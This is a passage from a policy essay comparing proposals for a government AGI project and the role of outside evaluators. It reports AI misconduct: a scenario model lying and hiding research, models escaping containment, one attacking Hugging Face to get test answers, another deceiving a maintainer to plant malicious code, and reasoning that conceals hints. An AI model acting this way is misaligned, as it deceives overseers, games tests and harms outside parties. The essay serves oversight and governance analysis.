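Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might suit a world where AI develops slowly. But he thinks an intelligence explosion would leave no time for years of careful evaluations and then pushing standards through a bureaucracy.

In *Superalignment*, his chapter on controlling such systems, Aschenbrenner explains why old methods would fail so suddenly. Labs control how models behave largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the lab trains it to give more answers like the ones they preferred. This works only if the raters can judge the answers. He imagines a model that writes a million lines of code in a language it invented, and a rater who has to decide whether the code contains a security hole. A lab could move from models that people can supervise to ones they can't in less than a year. He therefore wants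 a chain of command that takes the decision to build the next generation of models as seriously as a decision to launch a military operation.

He gives an example of a decision that this chain of command would face. In it, tests of a model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) have given ambiguous results, and there are warning signs that the next generation might go wrong. The project could delay the next training run by three months to learn more. But according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead with its own intelligence explosion.

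If a year brings ten years of progress, as Aschenbrenner assumes, a three-month delay would lose two and a half years' worth while competing with a rival that now has the same model. Going ahead might create a superintelligence that nobody controls. Aschenbrenner doesn't say whether he would delay or go ahead.

Few people would know that there was a choice about whether to stop. The researchers who took the measurements might not be cleared for the intelligence about China, and the intelligence officers couldn't judge the measurements. The project's director, some senior officials and the president would see both. A few members of Congress might get a briefing, quite possibly after the decision. METR and the British institute would know nothing about it, so no outsider could ask whether the warning signs were bad enough to stop or whether China had really stolen anything.

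The Manhattan Project shows why outsiders might want to ask about the intelligence about rivals too. The project began largely out of fear of a German bomb. In late 1944 American investigators found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having one, but work at Los Alamos went on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned when he learned this, and agreed not to tell his colleagues why.

Outside evaluators would struggle to keep up with the progress that Aschenbrenner expects. During a two-week test, the project would make nearly five months' worth of progress at the ordinary rate, and it might replace the model before the report was ready. But in his example the project is deciding whether to stop for three months, which would leave time for a second opinion.

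### What outside researchers would do

In his chapters on security and superalignment, Aschenbrenner gives outsiders no part in that second opinion. He estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and he wants them vetted, separated and intensively monitored.

Aschenbrenner is much more specific about the tests. He says researchers should plant faults in models and see whether safety training removes them. They should also set red lines in advance and work out what evidence would show that the next big increase in capability is safe. This is close to asking for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but he doesn't say who would write it or who would have to be convinced. He dismisses the labs' safety committees as "pretty meaningless". He mentions outside researchers only when he links to a call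 for grant proposals.

One of his suggested red lines is that a model's written reasoning must stay readable and reflect how it really reached its answer. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's review of his forecasts, cites later tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when a hint had influenced its answer, acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time. A strict reading of the red line would have stopped development there. But somebody has to decide how strictly to read it, and people racing to build AGI have an obvious reason to be lenient.

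Aschenbrenner's story about nuclear secrecy is also a good argument for outside checks. In 1940 Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it wouldn't work. Without Fermi's figures, Bothe's colleagues had nothing to check his result against. Germany turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed its bomb project. An AGI project closed to outsiders could make a similar mistake about the safety of its own model, and nobody outside would have the data to correct it.

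Aschenbrenner would have had less freedom to speak publicly inside the project he describes. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, a refusal he says cost him nearly $1 million in equity. He then published his essay, which drew on public information, his own ideas and what he calls "SF-gossip". Inside the project, less information would circulate informally, and a researcher with a clearance would have to submit a similar essay to the government before publishing it.

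### The checks he does name

Aschenbrenner expects Congress to be involved, partly because the project would cost trillions of dollars and partly "for checks-and-balances". In a footnote he recalls that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and adds, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here". He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

Senate confirmation improves on the Commission's text, which included no check. Senators could use a confirmation hearing to extract promises, such as regular briefings or access for outside testers. But they would vote only once, before the official had made any difficult decisions, and would have no say over a particular training run unless Congress passed a law giving them one.

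He also hopes that allies would act as a check. The United States would develop superintelligence together with Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members. Countries outside the alliance would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety commitments. His model for the alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their atomic work and promised not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. That agreement is a discouraging precedent because it was secret, and because allies can check a project only while its leader still needs them. Congress did not know about the agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, which cut Britain off from most American nuclear information. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948.

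Aschenbrenner also expects courts, the constitution and democratic norms, such as generals refusing illegal orders, to constrain the project. None of these checks would involve examining a model, and he doesn't explain how a judge or an ally would learn that a test had gone badly.

Aschenbrenner asks how the checks and balances would work and what a sane chain of command would look like, and acknowledges that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out". A year later, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposed some answers.

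### Governments and company boards

Aschenbrenner favors a government project partly because he thinks whoever commands superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he doesn't want a company's chief executive in that position. He argues that American institutions have restrained the government for centuries, and that Americans don't keep its nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies their own. The labs' special governance structures, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. About 700 employees threatened to resign, and the board took him back within five days.

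Aschenbrenner has a point, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The OpenAI affair also shows how little a board can do against its own staff. But the staff were themselves a check of sorts, because they could all leave. Researchers in a guarded facility would have less freedom to leave, so they would find it harder to threaten to do so.

Aschenbrenner calls his argument "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who distrusted sudden changes to old institutions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* replies that Burke's caution would instead favour stronger governance at the labs, a more gradual role for the state and several firms working in parallel. A crash programme under a single command would itself be a very sudden change.

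The institutions Aschenbrenner praises also earned their record mostly through work the public could see. A court can't act until someone knows enough to sue, and even Truman's wartime committee backed away from investigating the atomic bomb project. A company board should therefore be compared with secret government programmes, which have a much worse record than the government as a whole.

Aschenbrenner's own assumptions about automation are a bigger problem for the argument. He warns in a footnote that a chief executive could stage a coup without the employees' help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. The same would apply to a president. Generals can check a president by refusing illegal orders only while the president needs them, and Aschenbrenner expects AI to be running much of the military within years.

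### The oversight committee in "AI 2027"

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a race to superintelligence, with the kind of detail Aschenbrenner left for later. The leading lab is a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In the story, the people who know in January 2027 what its newest model can do are the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials, and Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years.

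In the AI 2027 scenario, a White House staffer drafts a memo listing options up to full nationalization of OpenBrain, the leading AI company. Tech executives talk the president out of nationalization, and he adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract instead. China still steals the model's weights, and military and intelligence staff then join the company's security team.

By September a later model, Agent-4, is doing most of the research, and the safety team has circumstantial evidence that it is working against them. The company keeps using it because a Chinese rival is two months behind. The public finds out in October, when a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House then expands OpenBrain's contract to create an Oversight Committee, on which government officials sit alongside the company's leaders.

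*AI 2027* has two endings. In the one where humans stay in control, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain quickly vets and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives the team five times as much expertise and makes it less prone to groupthink. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, catch them in contradictory lies and find that the model has been hiding its discoveries, so the company shuts it down. The authors say they don't recommend this ending as a plan.

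The story's order of events is plausible and awkward for Aschenbrenner, though a story can't show that a real committee would vote the right way or that the researchers would find the evidence. Nobody sets up a committee until an employee breaks secrecy rules, and the proof comes only after outsiders join the team. The constant monitoring and threats of prison in Aschenbrenner's forecast would make the leak less likely. The outsiders also arrive within weeks, although a real security clearance can take months.

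The committee has full access and can stop the work, which no outside reviewer can do today. But it also manages the project, so it is hardly independent. The president later uses the Defense Production Act to fold OpenBrain's competitors into the project, and the committee grows to between five and ten executives and as many officials, including the president. All members must approve changes to the rules governing the models' behaviour. Each can read the others' conversations with the models, so nobody can secretly use superintelligence to plot against the rest. These safeguards protect the members from one another but do little to protect anyone else if the members agree.

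### His forecasts so far

Aschenbrenner dated his predictions, so readers can check them. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes the New Yorker's judgment that several of Aschenbrenner's predictions have come true: AI outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks, Chinese spies have targeted AI companies, and spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defence budget. His political forecasts have been much less accurate.

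| Forecast | His date | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats PhDs at solving problems | 2025–26 | Happened |
| AI infrastructure spending rivals the US defence budget | 2027 | Happened early |
| The leading labs merge into a national effort | 2026–28 | Not so far |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | 2026–28 | Not so far |
| Democracies form a coalition to build AGI | 2026–28 | Not so far |
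| The core research team moves to a secure site | Late 2026–28 | Not so far |
| An intelligence explosion is under way | 2028–29 | Too early to judge |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Too early to judge |

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that the government has sometimes done the opposite of what Aschenbrenner forecast. It loosened export controls on chips, and in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell some advanced chips to China if the government got 25% of the revenue. Defence contracts did grow, and Claude became the first AI model authorized for classified networks. This is a bit like the Boeing arrangement Aschenbrenner had in mind, except that the labs signed separate contracts and kept competing.

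Aschenbrenner thought officials would take over AI development once they saw what AI could do. The models have become about as capable as he expected, but the labs still belong to their shareholders, which suggests capability alone isn't enough to prompt a takeover. He could still be right, since his forecast runs to 2028 and he expected the takeover to happen suddenly. For now, outside evaluators can still test the labs' models by agreement, which they might not be able to do if his political forecasts had come true on schedule.

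Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund that bets on AI, so he has a financial stake in his predictions. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028* (Dina, 2026) reports that he made that forecast in a letter to investors dated November 24, 2026. He also disclosed in the letter that the fund had lost 65% in the third quarter, though it was up 88.5% for the year through September. In 2024 he wrote that a project would "dearly need" a couple of years before the intelligence explosion to secure the labs, prepare officials and get a merged lab working. If his new date is right, a government that started now would barely have that long, and it would have to invent the checks and balances at the same time.

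## Gladstone AI's report on a secure superintelligence project

Aschenbrenner left others to work out how a government project would run and who would restrain its leaders. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who advise the US government on AI, spent the next year on these questions and published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025. About half of its 62 pages cover security. Five pages cover the chain of command, partly by listing open questions, and one sentence covers outside evaluators.

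### The authors and their sources

The Harrises founded Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm. In 2022 the State Department commissioned an earlier report from them on the dangers of AI. That report came out in March 2024 and drew on more than 200 interviews.

For the new report, Gladstone AI interviewed over 100 people, including researchers and executives at the leading labs, intelligence officers, constitutional lawyers and people who build data centres. In November 2024 its team toured a working AI data centre with former special forces operators, who looked for its weak points.

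In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview with Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Jeremie says the report mostly avoids legal powers and how agencies would organize a project. It includes some thoughts on these topics because officials offered them, but he says they aren't "set in stone". The report's evidence is therefore strongest on physical security and weakest on oversight.

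Gladstone AI also says it takes no position on whether the government should start a project. Labenz told Jeremie and Edouard that he had read the report as a warning, and Jeremie replied that other readers kept asking why they were telling people to start one. Edouard called the report "a bit of a Rorschach test". It seems less neutral to me, or at least more urgent, since it calls for construction of secure facilities to start "yesterday". Gladstone's defence is that most of the security measures make sense even if private labs build superintelligence on their own.

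### What readers can check

The Harrises replaced sensitive passages with rows of asterisks of random length, so nobody can tell how much is missing. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the Harrises said an unredacted version had circulated in the Trump White House.

Readers can check some claims, such as those about chip factories, against public sources. But most of the evidence about the labs comes from people the Harrises don't name, so readers have to trust the Harrises' judgement of who would know. They write that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its security "appear outdated". Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found the general worry reasonable.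 He pointed out that criminal gangs had already hacked the chipmaker Nvidia, and that Chinese intelligence is far more capable than those gangs.

Gladstone AI found that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. On the podcast, however, both brothers valued the facility at $10 billion. They may have misspoken or meant a different site, but the redactions make it impossible to find out.

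The Harrises black out parts of their policy as well as the details of attacks, though hiding attack details is easier to defend. They say a key aim of the project would be to develop "AI-powered denial capabilities" to stabilize the world, but black out what these are. They also write that the president has ways to deal with researchers who fail the security checks, and black those out too.

### What they found about security

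The Harrises conclude that no existing AI data centre could keep out a determined foreign state. Several teams have looked into upgrading existing buildings and provisionally decided that it can't be done. The project would therefore need new sites, preferably far from cities.

The hardware is also a problem. China makes many of the parts in American data centres and is the only supplier of some. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and moving this production to the United States would take years.

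The Harrises found that the labs' culture puts speed before security. One former OpenAI researcher told them about two serious weaknesses that the company had left unfixed for months. The brothers think a superintelligence project would need level 5 on RAND's security scale, and an expert who works with the labs estimated that reaching even level 4 would take at least a year and a half.

They don't expect perfect security, but Edouard says on the podcast that they want to make an attack so demanding that the United States would see who was behind it and could retaliate. They also want the project to work with intelligence agencies on operations against rival AI projects from the first day. This would put part of the project among the government's most secret activities, about which even most members of Congress get little information.

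The Harrises also warn that nobody may be able to control a superintelligent system, and want the project to plan for that.

### Who would be in charge

The Harrises say the project's leaders should ultimately answer to elected representatives, as the armed forces do, but they don't say who would command the project.

If a single department owned the project, Gladstone AI thinks it would have to be the Energy Department, which has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the specialists Gladstone asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Gladstone expects a public-private partnership in which the labs do most of the building, while the government supervises at a high level and closely monitors security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

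Private investors would keep paying for much of the work, in return for profits from any models the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, because investors have little reason to. Government funding is good for safety review because the reviewers' budget wouldn't depend on the companies they review. Selling some models would also let outsiders test them, though the most dangerous ones would presumably stay inside the project.

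The Harrises use nuclear command as a model for an AI project's chain of command. Specialists told them that the president doesn't always have to order a launch, because some commanders have had authority to act when time is short. The Harrises suggest that an AI project could similarly let security officers make a few narrow, urgent decisions and refer the rest to their superiors.

The nuclear example is less reassuring about accountability. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him, and the public didn't get confirmation of this until decades later.

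The Harrises recognize another difference, which is that a nuclear commander has few choices, whereas someone typing instructions to an AI can ask for almost anything. They want a way to check those instructions, and suggest that nobody should be alone with a model that has become very good at persuasion. They leave several questions to the project's designers:

- How many people must approve a major decision, and which decisions count as major?
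- Who tests whether the people in the chain are under foreign influence?
- How can the project remove a compromised leader without giving someone a tool for removing honest ones?

### Checks on the leaders

The Harrises warn that the project could make a political appointee with a four-year term more powerful than any leader in history. They want checks in place from the start, and they want the project to be able to halt if it suffers a serious security breach, if the AI looks too hard to control, or if oversight is failing.

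The Harrises suggest that several leaders should approve the riskiest training runs, with different people representing strategy, security and control. In Aschenbrenner's example of the three-month delay, someone responsible for considering the warning signs would take part in the decision. Perrigo interprets the proposal as letting the leaders responsible for control block more powerful systems. That would be a strong check, but the Harrises ask for "sign-off" without saying whether one leader's refusal is enough to block a run.

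The report also relays a former intelligence executive's suggestion for an "ombudsman of AI control", a full-time technical expert with "some amount of authority" over what the project develops and uses. Ombudsmen usually investigate complaints independently, but this one would report to the project's leaders, who could presumably also replace the ombudsman.

The most practical proposal in Gladstone AI's report is that the oversight team should talk to researchers directly and constantly. Dozens of people in government and the labs complained to Gladstone that company policy teams filter what officials hear. One former researcher said labs were cracking down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. The report also calls for whistleblower protections and a duty to report problems.

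But the protections the Harrises describe are for researchers who take concerns to the project's leaders against the wishes of lab executives. These protections help if a company is hiding something from the government, but do little if the project's leaders are hiding it. The Harrises don't mention inspectors general or congressional committees as other places to take concerns.

Gladstone AI does want Congress to fund the project, through "no-year" money that stays available until spent. This would protect the work from budget fights, but Gladstone acknowledges in a footnote that Congress would lose some of its power over the budget. The Commission's multiyear contracts would have the same effect.

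The Harrises argue that public, democratic oversight would help the United States win allies, because China couldn't credibly offer the same. They want the government to commit to as much transparency as it can. But they list freedom of information requests among the ways secrets could leak, and say only a small group can know about major decisions. They don't explain what the public would see to make the oversight credible.

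### Vetting and foreign researchers

As in Aschenbrenner's forecast, staff would face strict vetting and constant monitoring. In the Harrises' version, the project would check staff members' travel histories and could review their personal phones and laptops. Labenz said this was beginning to sound a lot like China. Edouard replied that the original Manhattan Project had read its scientists' letters, but added that Fuchs stole the secrets anyway.

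The Harrises think the ordinary clearance process is too slow for this project and misses useful information. One expert told them that a criminal record in one county may not turn up after the person moves to another. They would use private background-check companies instead, and have the president issue an order that ties access to the results. The order would also let labs hire and fire people based on the checks without being sued for wrongful dismissal. People who lose an ordinary clearance can usually ask for reasons and appeal, but the Harrises don't say whether anyone could appeal a private company's finding.

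The vetting would matter most for foreign researchers. A senior researcher at one lab told the Harrises that "well over 50%" of researchers at the leading labs were born abroad, and that many lab employees were Chinese nationals. The Harrises say that China's security ministry pressures people of Chinese descent, including some US citizens, by threatening their relatives in China. They also call Chinese researchers invaluable to American AI. On the podcast, Jeremie cited the wartime internment of Japanese Americans as an example of where such fears can lead.

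A project that treated Chinese ancestry as a warning sign could drive away people it needs. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which looked for Chinese spying in companies and universities from 2018, ended in 2022 after several cases against academics collapsed and critics accused it of bias.

The Harrises would rather vet and hire foreign researchers than exclude them. They suggest "aggressively expanding" Limited Access Authorizations, which let people who aren't US citizens see some classified information. The current rules make this harder. According to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that handles clearances, such an authorization goes no higher than Secret, covers one programme, and ends when that programme does.

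The Pentagon's guidance, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2026), reserves the authorizations for "rare circumstances" in which a foreigner has an unusual skill that the department urgently needs and can't get from a citizen who has a clearance or could get one. A 1995 executive order also bars foreigners from seeing anything the United States wouldn't release to their own country.

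That last rule would bar Chinese researchers from almost everything the project did. Even British researchers couldn't see Top Secret material through this route, and much of a project to build what the Harrises consider a weapon would probably be Top Secret. A president could change the 1995 order, but issuing more authorizations under the present rules wouldn't solve the problem.

### Could outside evaluators get in the same way?

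The Harrises mention outside evaluators in only one sentence, in a passage about partners the project should work with. They write that the project would need organizations that specialize in "AI auditing, evaluations and control", along with universities. They don't say whether these organizations would see the model weights, whom they would answer to, whether they could stop a training run, or what they could publish.

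A footnote describes a more independent option, in which the Energy Department would fund a group of federally funded research centres to oversee the project. Liu suggested the same kind of centre for the government's current tests. But if the Energy Department also owned the project, it would be paying both the builders and their overseers.

The Energy Department already has a somewhat better model. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to review safety at the department's nuclear weapons sites. The board can't close a site, but it is independent of the department and publishes recommendations that the energy secretary has to answer. The Harrises chose the department partly for its nuclear experience, and could have proposed a similar board.

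Limited Access Authorizations would be a poor way to give foreign evaluators access. The STIG Viewer text excludes anyone who represents "a foreign government or other entity", which would rule out staff sent by the UK AI Security Institute and perhaps foreign employees of METR. The project would also have to certify that it urgently needed each evaluator, whose job would be to criticize it.

Fast private vetting looks more promising, at least for Americans. The Harrises propose it for the project's own staff, but the government could also use it for a METR team. The team would be small and could test a model on the project's own computers without learning how the researchers had trained it, so the algorithmic secrets that worry both Aschenbrenner and the Harrises would stay safe.

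Gladstone AI also accepts some security risk to keep researchers productive, so it could accept a little more to get a second opinion. But vetting only makes evaluators eligible, and the project would still decide whether to invite them.

The Harrises' report gives some idea of what evaluators might be able to publish. Edouard said they released it partly so that specialists could point to a passage and explain why it was wrong. An evaluation with the dangerous details removed could be useful in the same way. But evaluators with clearances would have less freedom than the Harrises, who could criticize the labs without their approval.

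## Hammond's Manhattan Project for AI safety

Samuel Hammond wanted secure sites mainly to contain dangerous models, whereas Aschenbrenner and the Harrises want them mainly to keep out Chinese spies. Hammond is an economist who now directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank. In May 2023, two years before the Harrises published their proposal, he called in Politico Magazine for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety". A week later, he explained on the foundation's blog that the leading labs would tell the government their plans, agree on safety rules together and do their riskiest work in government data centres.

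Hammond's plan would also require companies to accept external audits, which neither the Commission nor Aschenbrenner asked for. But he mentions audits only for medium-risk research.

### What the project would do

Hammond wrote his proposal two months after GPT-4's release. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their date for a weak form of AGI from about 2040 to 2026. Hammond thought the usual process, in which agencies consult one another and then invite public comments, would be far too slow.

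Hammond wanted the government to compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture. The Energy Department or another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (which now houses CAISI), would oversee it. The venture would write shared safety rules, make the labs work together on safety research, and build air-gapped data centres, which have no physical connection to outside networks. It would also train models for government use.

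For outsiders, the most important part of the proposal is a set of "testbeds" where academics and other external scientists could study the insides of large models. Few researchers outside the labs had that kind of access, or the computers to use it. The labs had made little progress themselves. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much older GPT-2, it found good explanations for only about 1,000 of 307,200, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. Hammond wanted the government to pay many more people to do this work. He would keep some of the data centres top secret and use the rest mainly for this research.

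In the secret ones, researchers would run experiments that he considered too risky for a company, such as deliberately training a model to misbehave in order to study how it does so. They would also train models far larger than the market would pay for. Hammond accepted that this might produce a superintelligence by accident, but argued that if controlling AI is as hard as the pessimists think, either everyone is "dead anyway" or the project will produce real evidence for shutting down AI development.

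A third possibility is that the project itself causes the disaster, years before any company could have afforded to build a system capable of it. Evidence supporting a shutdown would help only if it got out of the top-secret sites and someone independent could check it.

### The three tiers

Hammond modelled his tiers on the safety levels of biology labs.

| Tier | What it covers | What companies must do |
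|---|---|---|
| Green, "full steam ahead" | Using or extending existing large models, including nearly all products then on sale | Nothing new |
| Orange, "proceed with caution" | Medium-risk research, such as models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 | Disclose plans in confidence, agree to safety testing and external audits, keep the model weights private |
| Red, "here be dragons" | High-risk research, including the largest training runs | Train only in secured, government-owned data centres, under official oversight |

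Hammond compared Red work to "gain of function" research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Only the companies in the venture would have clearance for Red work. Every AI company under US jurisdiction would have to disclose medium- and high-risk research.

### One model's way up

If OpenAI had kept enlarging GPT-4 under these rules, the model would have started in Green, where OpenAI could build whatever products it liked on it. In a podcast with the journalist Robert Wright that month, Hammond was happy for developers to connect GPT-4 to a wide range of other software, but not to do the same with GPT-5.

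Outside review of a Green model depends on the company's goodwill, as it did when OpenAI invited the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, to test GPT-4 before its release. The testbeds would go further by letting scientists look inside the model as well as type questions into it.

OpenAI then plans a somewhat stronger model, which puts it in Orange. It tells the project's officials its plans and submits to tests and an external audit. This would improve on METR's voluntary agreements, because OpenAI could no longer turn every auditor away. But Hammond doesn't say who would choose or pay the auditors, whether they would see the weights, or whether a bad result would stop the release. The confidentiality he asks for applies to the company's plans, so auditors could perhaps publish their findings, but he doesn't guarantee it.

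OpenAI's next training run is big enough for Red, so its researchers move it to a government data centre that has no internet connection and may be top secret. They still do the work, while officials watch and rival labs help plan how to build and test the most powerful models. Hammond wants extensive testing at this stage too, but OpenAI can no longer simply invite METR in because the government owns the building. If the site is top secret, METR's staff would also need clearances.

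If OpenAI later wanted to sell the model, the company would have to take it out of the data centre. That would be a natural point for Hammond to require an external audit, but he doesn't discuss how a Red model would leave.

### Whether the audits continue in Red

The biology comparison suggests that the requirements for Orange projects should also apply to Red ones. American labs have four biosafety levels, and each keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more. If Hammond's tiers work the same way, a Red project would face all the requirements of an Orange project, including external audits, plus the guards and the air gap.

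However, his separate list of requirements for Red has official oversight in place of the audits. He mentions clearance for the companies but not for auditors. He also wants independent safety groups, including the Alignment Research Center, to have a large say in the project's research, and suggests that the project might recruit them to run it. Recruiting them would bring good people into the project, but they would then be evaluating their own project.

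As written, the proposal probably replaces external audits with official oversight, so outsiders would lose their guaranteed role just when the models become most dangerous. Hammond may not have considered this, since he was sketching an idea in a blog post. Adding one sentence to the Red tier would restore that role on paper.

Official overseers would have a conflict of interest, however good they were at the job, because they would belong to the project that owns the data centres and wants the models built. The government has faced a similar conflict in biology labs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) inspects labs that handle dangerous pathogens but also runs some of them, so since 2012 the Agriculture Department has led inspections of the CDC's own labs. Inspectors from the Commerce Department could likewise inspect an AI project in the Energy Department. They would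 still answer to the same president, so this would be less independent than an audit by METR, but it would be better than having the project inspect itself.

### From a project to oversight of the labs

By 2024 Hammond was writing less about a state project and more about monitoring private labs. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety Five Theses on AI*, which he wrote that year, he argues that the government should monitor the leading labs closely, and that people who dislike most AI regulation can still support this. None of the theses calls for a state project. He would require safety tests and disclosures from labs that use more than a set amount of computing power for training, a threshold he treats as a temporary way to identify the labs. He also defends President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to get the disclosures.

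Hammond thought most other AI regulation was premature because lawmakers would be writing detailed rules for a technology that was still changing. In 2023 he had made a similar complaint about the European Union and argued that licences would hurt open-source developers without stopping criminals.

Hammond had become more wary of superintelligence, or at least blunter about it. In 2023 he wrote that AGI was coming "whether we like it or not". In the theses he separates the spread of AI, which he considers inevitable, from building a single superintelligence, which he calls a goal that two or three American companies have chosen. He thinks creating one would be dangerous and destabilizing even if it proved easy to control. A government that agreed with him would seem to have little reason to train enormous models ahead of the market. Hammond might answer that he never expected the project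 to perfect a superintelligence, only to learn what large models do before companies build them.

When the US-China Commission recommended its own Manhattan Project in November 2024, Hammond posted the news on X with a siren emoji. The forum discussion *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* quotes his post, which describes a programme "to race to AGI" and offers no opinion of it. The Commission had used his comparison for nearly the opposite purpose, since he had wanted the labs to stop racing one another. A commenter in the same discussion searched the Commission's full report for "alignment" and found no use of the word in the AI sense.

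He has since become sceptical that the government could own the labs. In June 2026 he told Ufberg, in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, that buying the companies outright was implausible, partly because they cost so much and partly because the government would probably damage them. He thought Washington was much more likely to steer them through contracts, export controls and White House pressure, though he offered this more as a prediction than a recommendation.

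His think tank now works on the government's ability to test private models. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Updates from the AI Team*, a draft bill in Congress included $100 million for CAISI, in line with a colleague's recommendation. Hammond has been writing about export controls, but he discussed his Manhattan Project proposal again that August in Wright's *Fasten Your Bot-belts* (2026).

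### The air gap after the 2026 escapes

The air gap looks like a better idea now than in 2023. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), Hammond recounts how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to its test. OpenAI's agents were on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot have also reported models breaking containment.

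Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* quotes a journalist's report that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system, which it didn't monitor by default. Hammond said the attack on HuggingFace "shouldn't have happened, full stop".

Hammond's plan would have kept the model off the internet, so it couldn't have attacked Hugging Face. The plan would also have placed officials on site, and they might have asked why nobody was monitoring the model.

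Outside evaluators have had the same problem. Hammond reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented ten cases of models taking unauthorized actions on the internet during its tests. In one, Anthropic's Mythos tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project by deceiving its maintainer. These cases are a fair argument against sending the most dangerous models to evaluators' own computers, but a much weaker one against letting evaluators test them inside a government data centre, where the air gap would keep the models off the internet.

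The attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly within days of discovering it. An escape attempt inside an air-gapped site, however, would harm nobody outside, so nobody outside would have a reason to ask about it. Because the project would be secret, the public would learn of the attempt only if the project chose to report it.

### Cost

Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million. The original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in 2023 dollars. He called that "pocket change" for the government, about a sixth of what it lost to unemployment-benefit fraud during the pandemic. He thought several billion dollars would buy an early look at what was coming.

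A budget of a few billion dollars was reasonable in 2023, but companies now spend so much on AI that it wouldn't put the government ahead of them. A better guide to the price is the original Manhattan Project, whose peak share of the economy would be about $150 billion a year today. The rest of Hammond's plan has aged better. External audits and testbeds for scientists would cost a small fraction of that amount, and the government could pay for both without owning the world's largest computers.

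### Capture by the big labs

Hammond worried that established industries would take over any ordinary regulation of AI and use it to protect themselves. He thought a project could avoid this by working at "arms-length" from industry. But he also wanted the three leading labs to join the venture and help decide which research it covered. A start-up that wanted to train a very large model would need access to data centres its biggest competitors already used, and would have to follow disclosure rules those competitors had helped write.

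Hammond later argues that requiring tests and disclosures for training runs costing over $100 million is no real barrier, because anyone who can afford the run can afford the tests. Mowshowitz agrees in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*. He concedes that the government could in theory raise the requirements until they cost tens of millions of dollars, but he thinks companies should worry more about failing the tests than about paying for them.

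This is convincing for Orange, where the main burden is testing. It doesn't help a company that can't get into Red at all.

### Who sets the tiers

Hammond expected negotiators, advised by experts, to define the tiers. They could use computing power as a rough guide to risk and lower the threshold as training became more efficient. He was right that the threshold would need to change. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million, far below the $100 million in his theses, on the final training run of a model that competed with the best American ones. His original examples also became outdated quickly, because every leading model on sale today is well beyond GPT-4. A regulator who kept to the 2023 wording would have almost nothing left in Green.

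Lawmakers have the same trouble with the term "frontier model". The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition would burden fairly harmless models with unnecessary rules. Charles Jennings, an AI strategist whom Ufberg also interviewed, would leave the judgement to experts. Companies would have to convince the experts that a powerful model was safe before releasing it, much as drug companies must with a new medicine.

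Hammond leans towards giving officials discretion, because events move fast and nobody knows where they will lead. That seems sensible for an ordinary safety rule, but in his tiers the line between Orange and Red may also determine whether outsiders can examine a model. Officials who disliked an auditor's findings could declare the next version too dangerous for Orange and move it into a top-secret data centre. They might be right about the danger, but the auditor would no longer be able to check.

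## Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features for a centralized project

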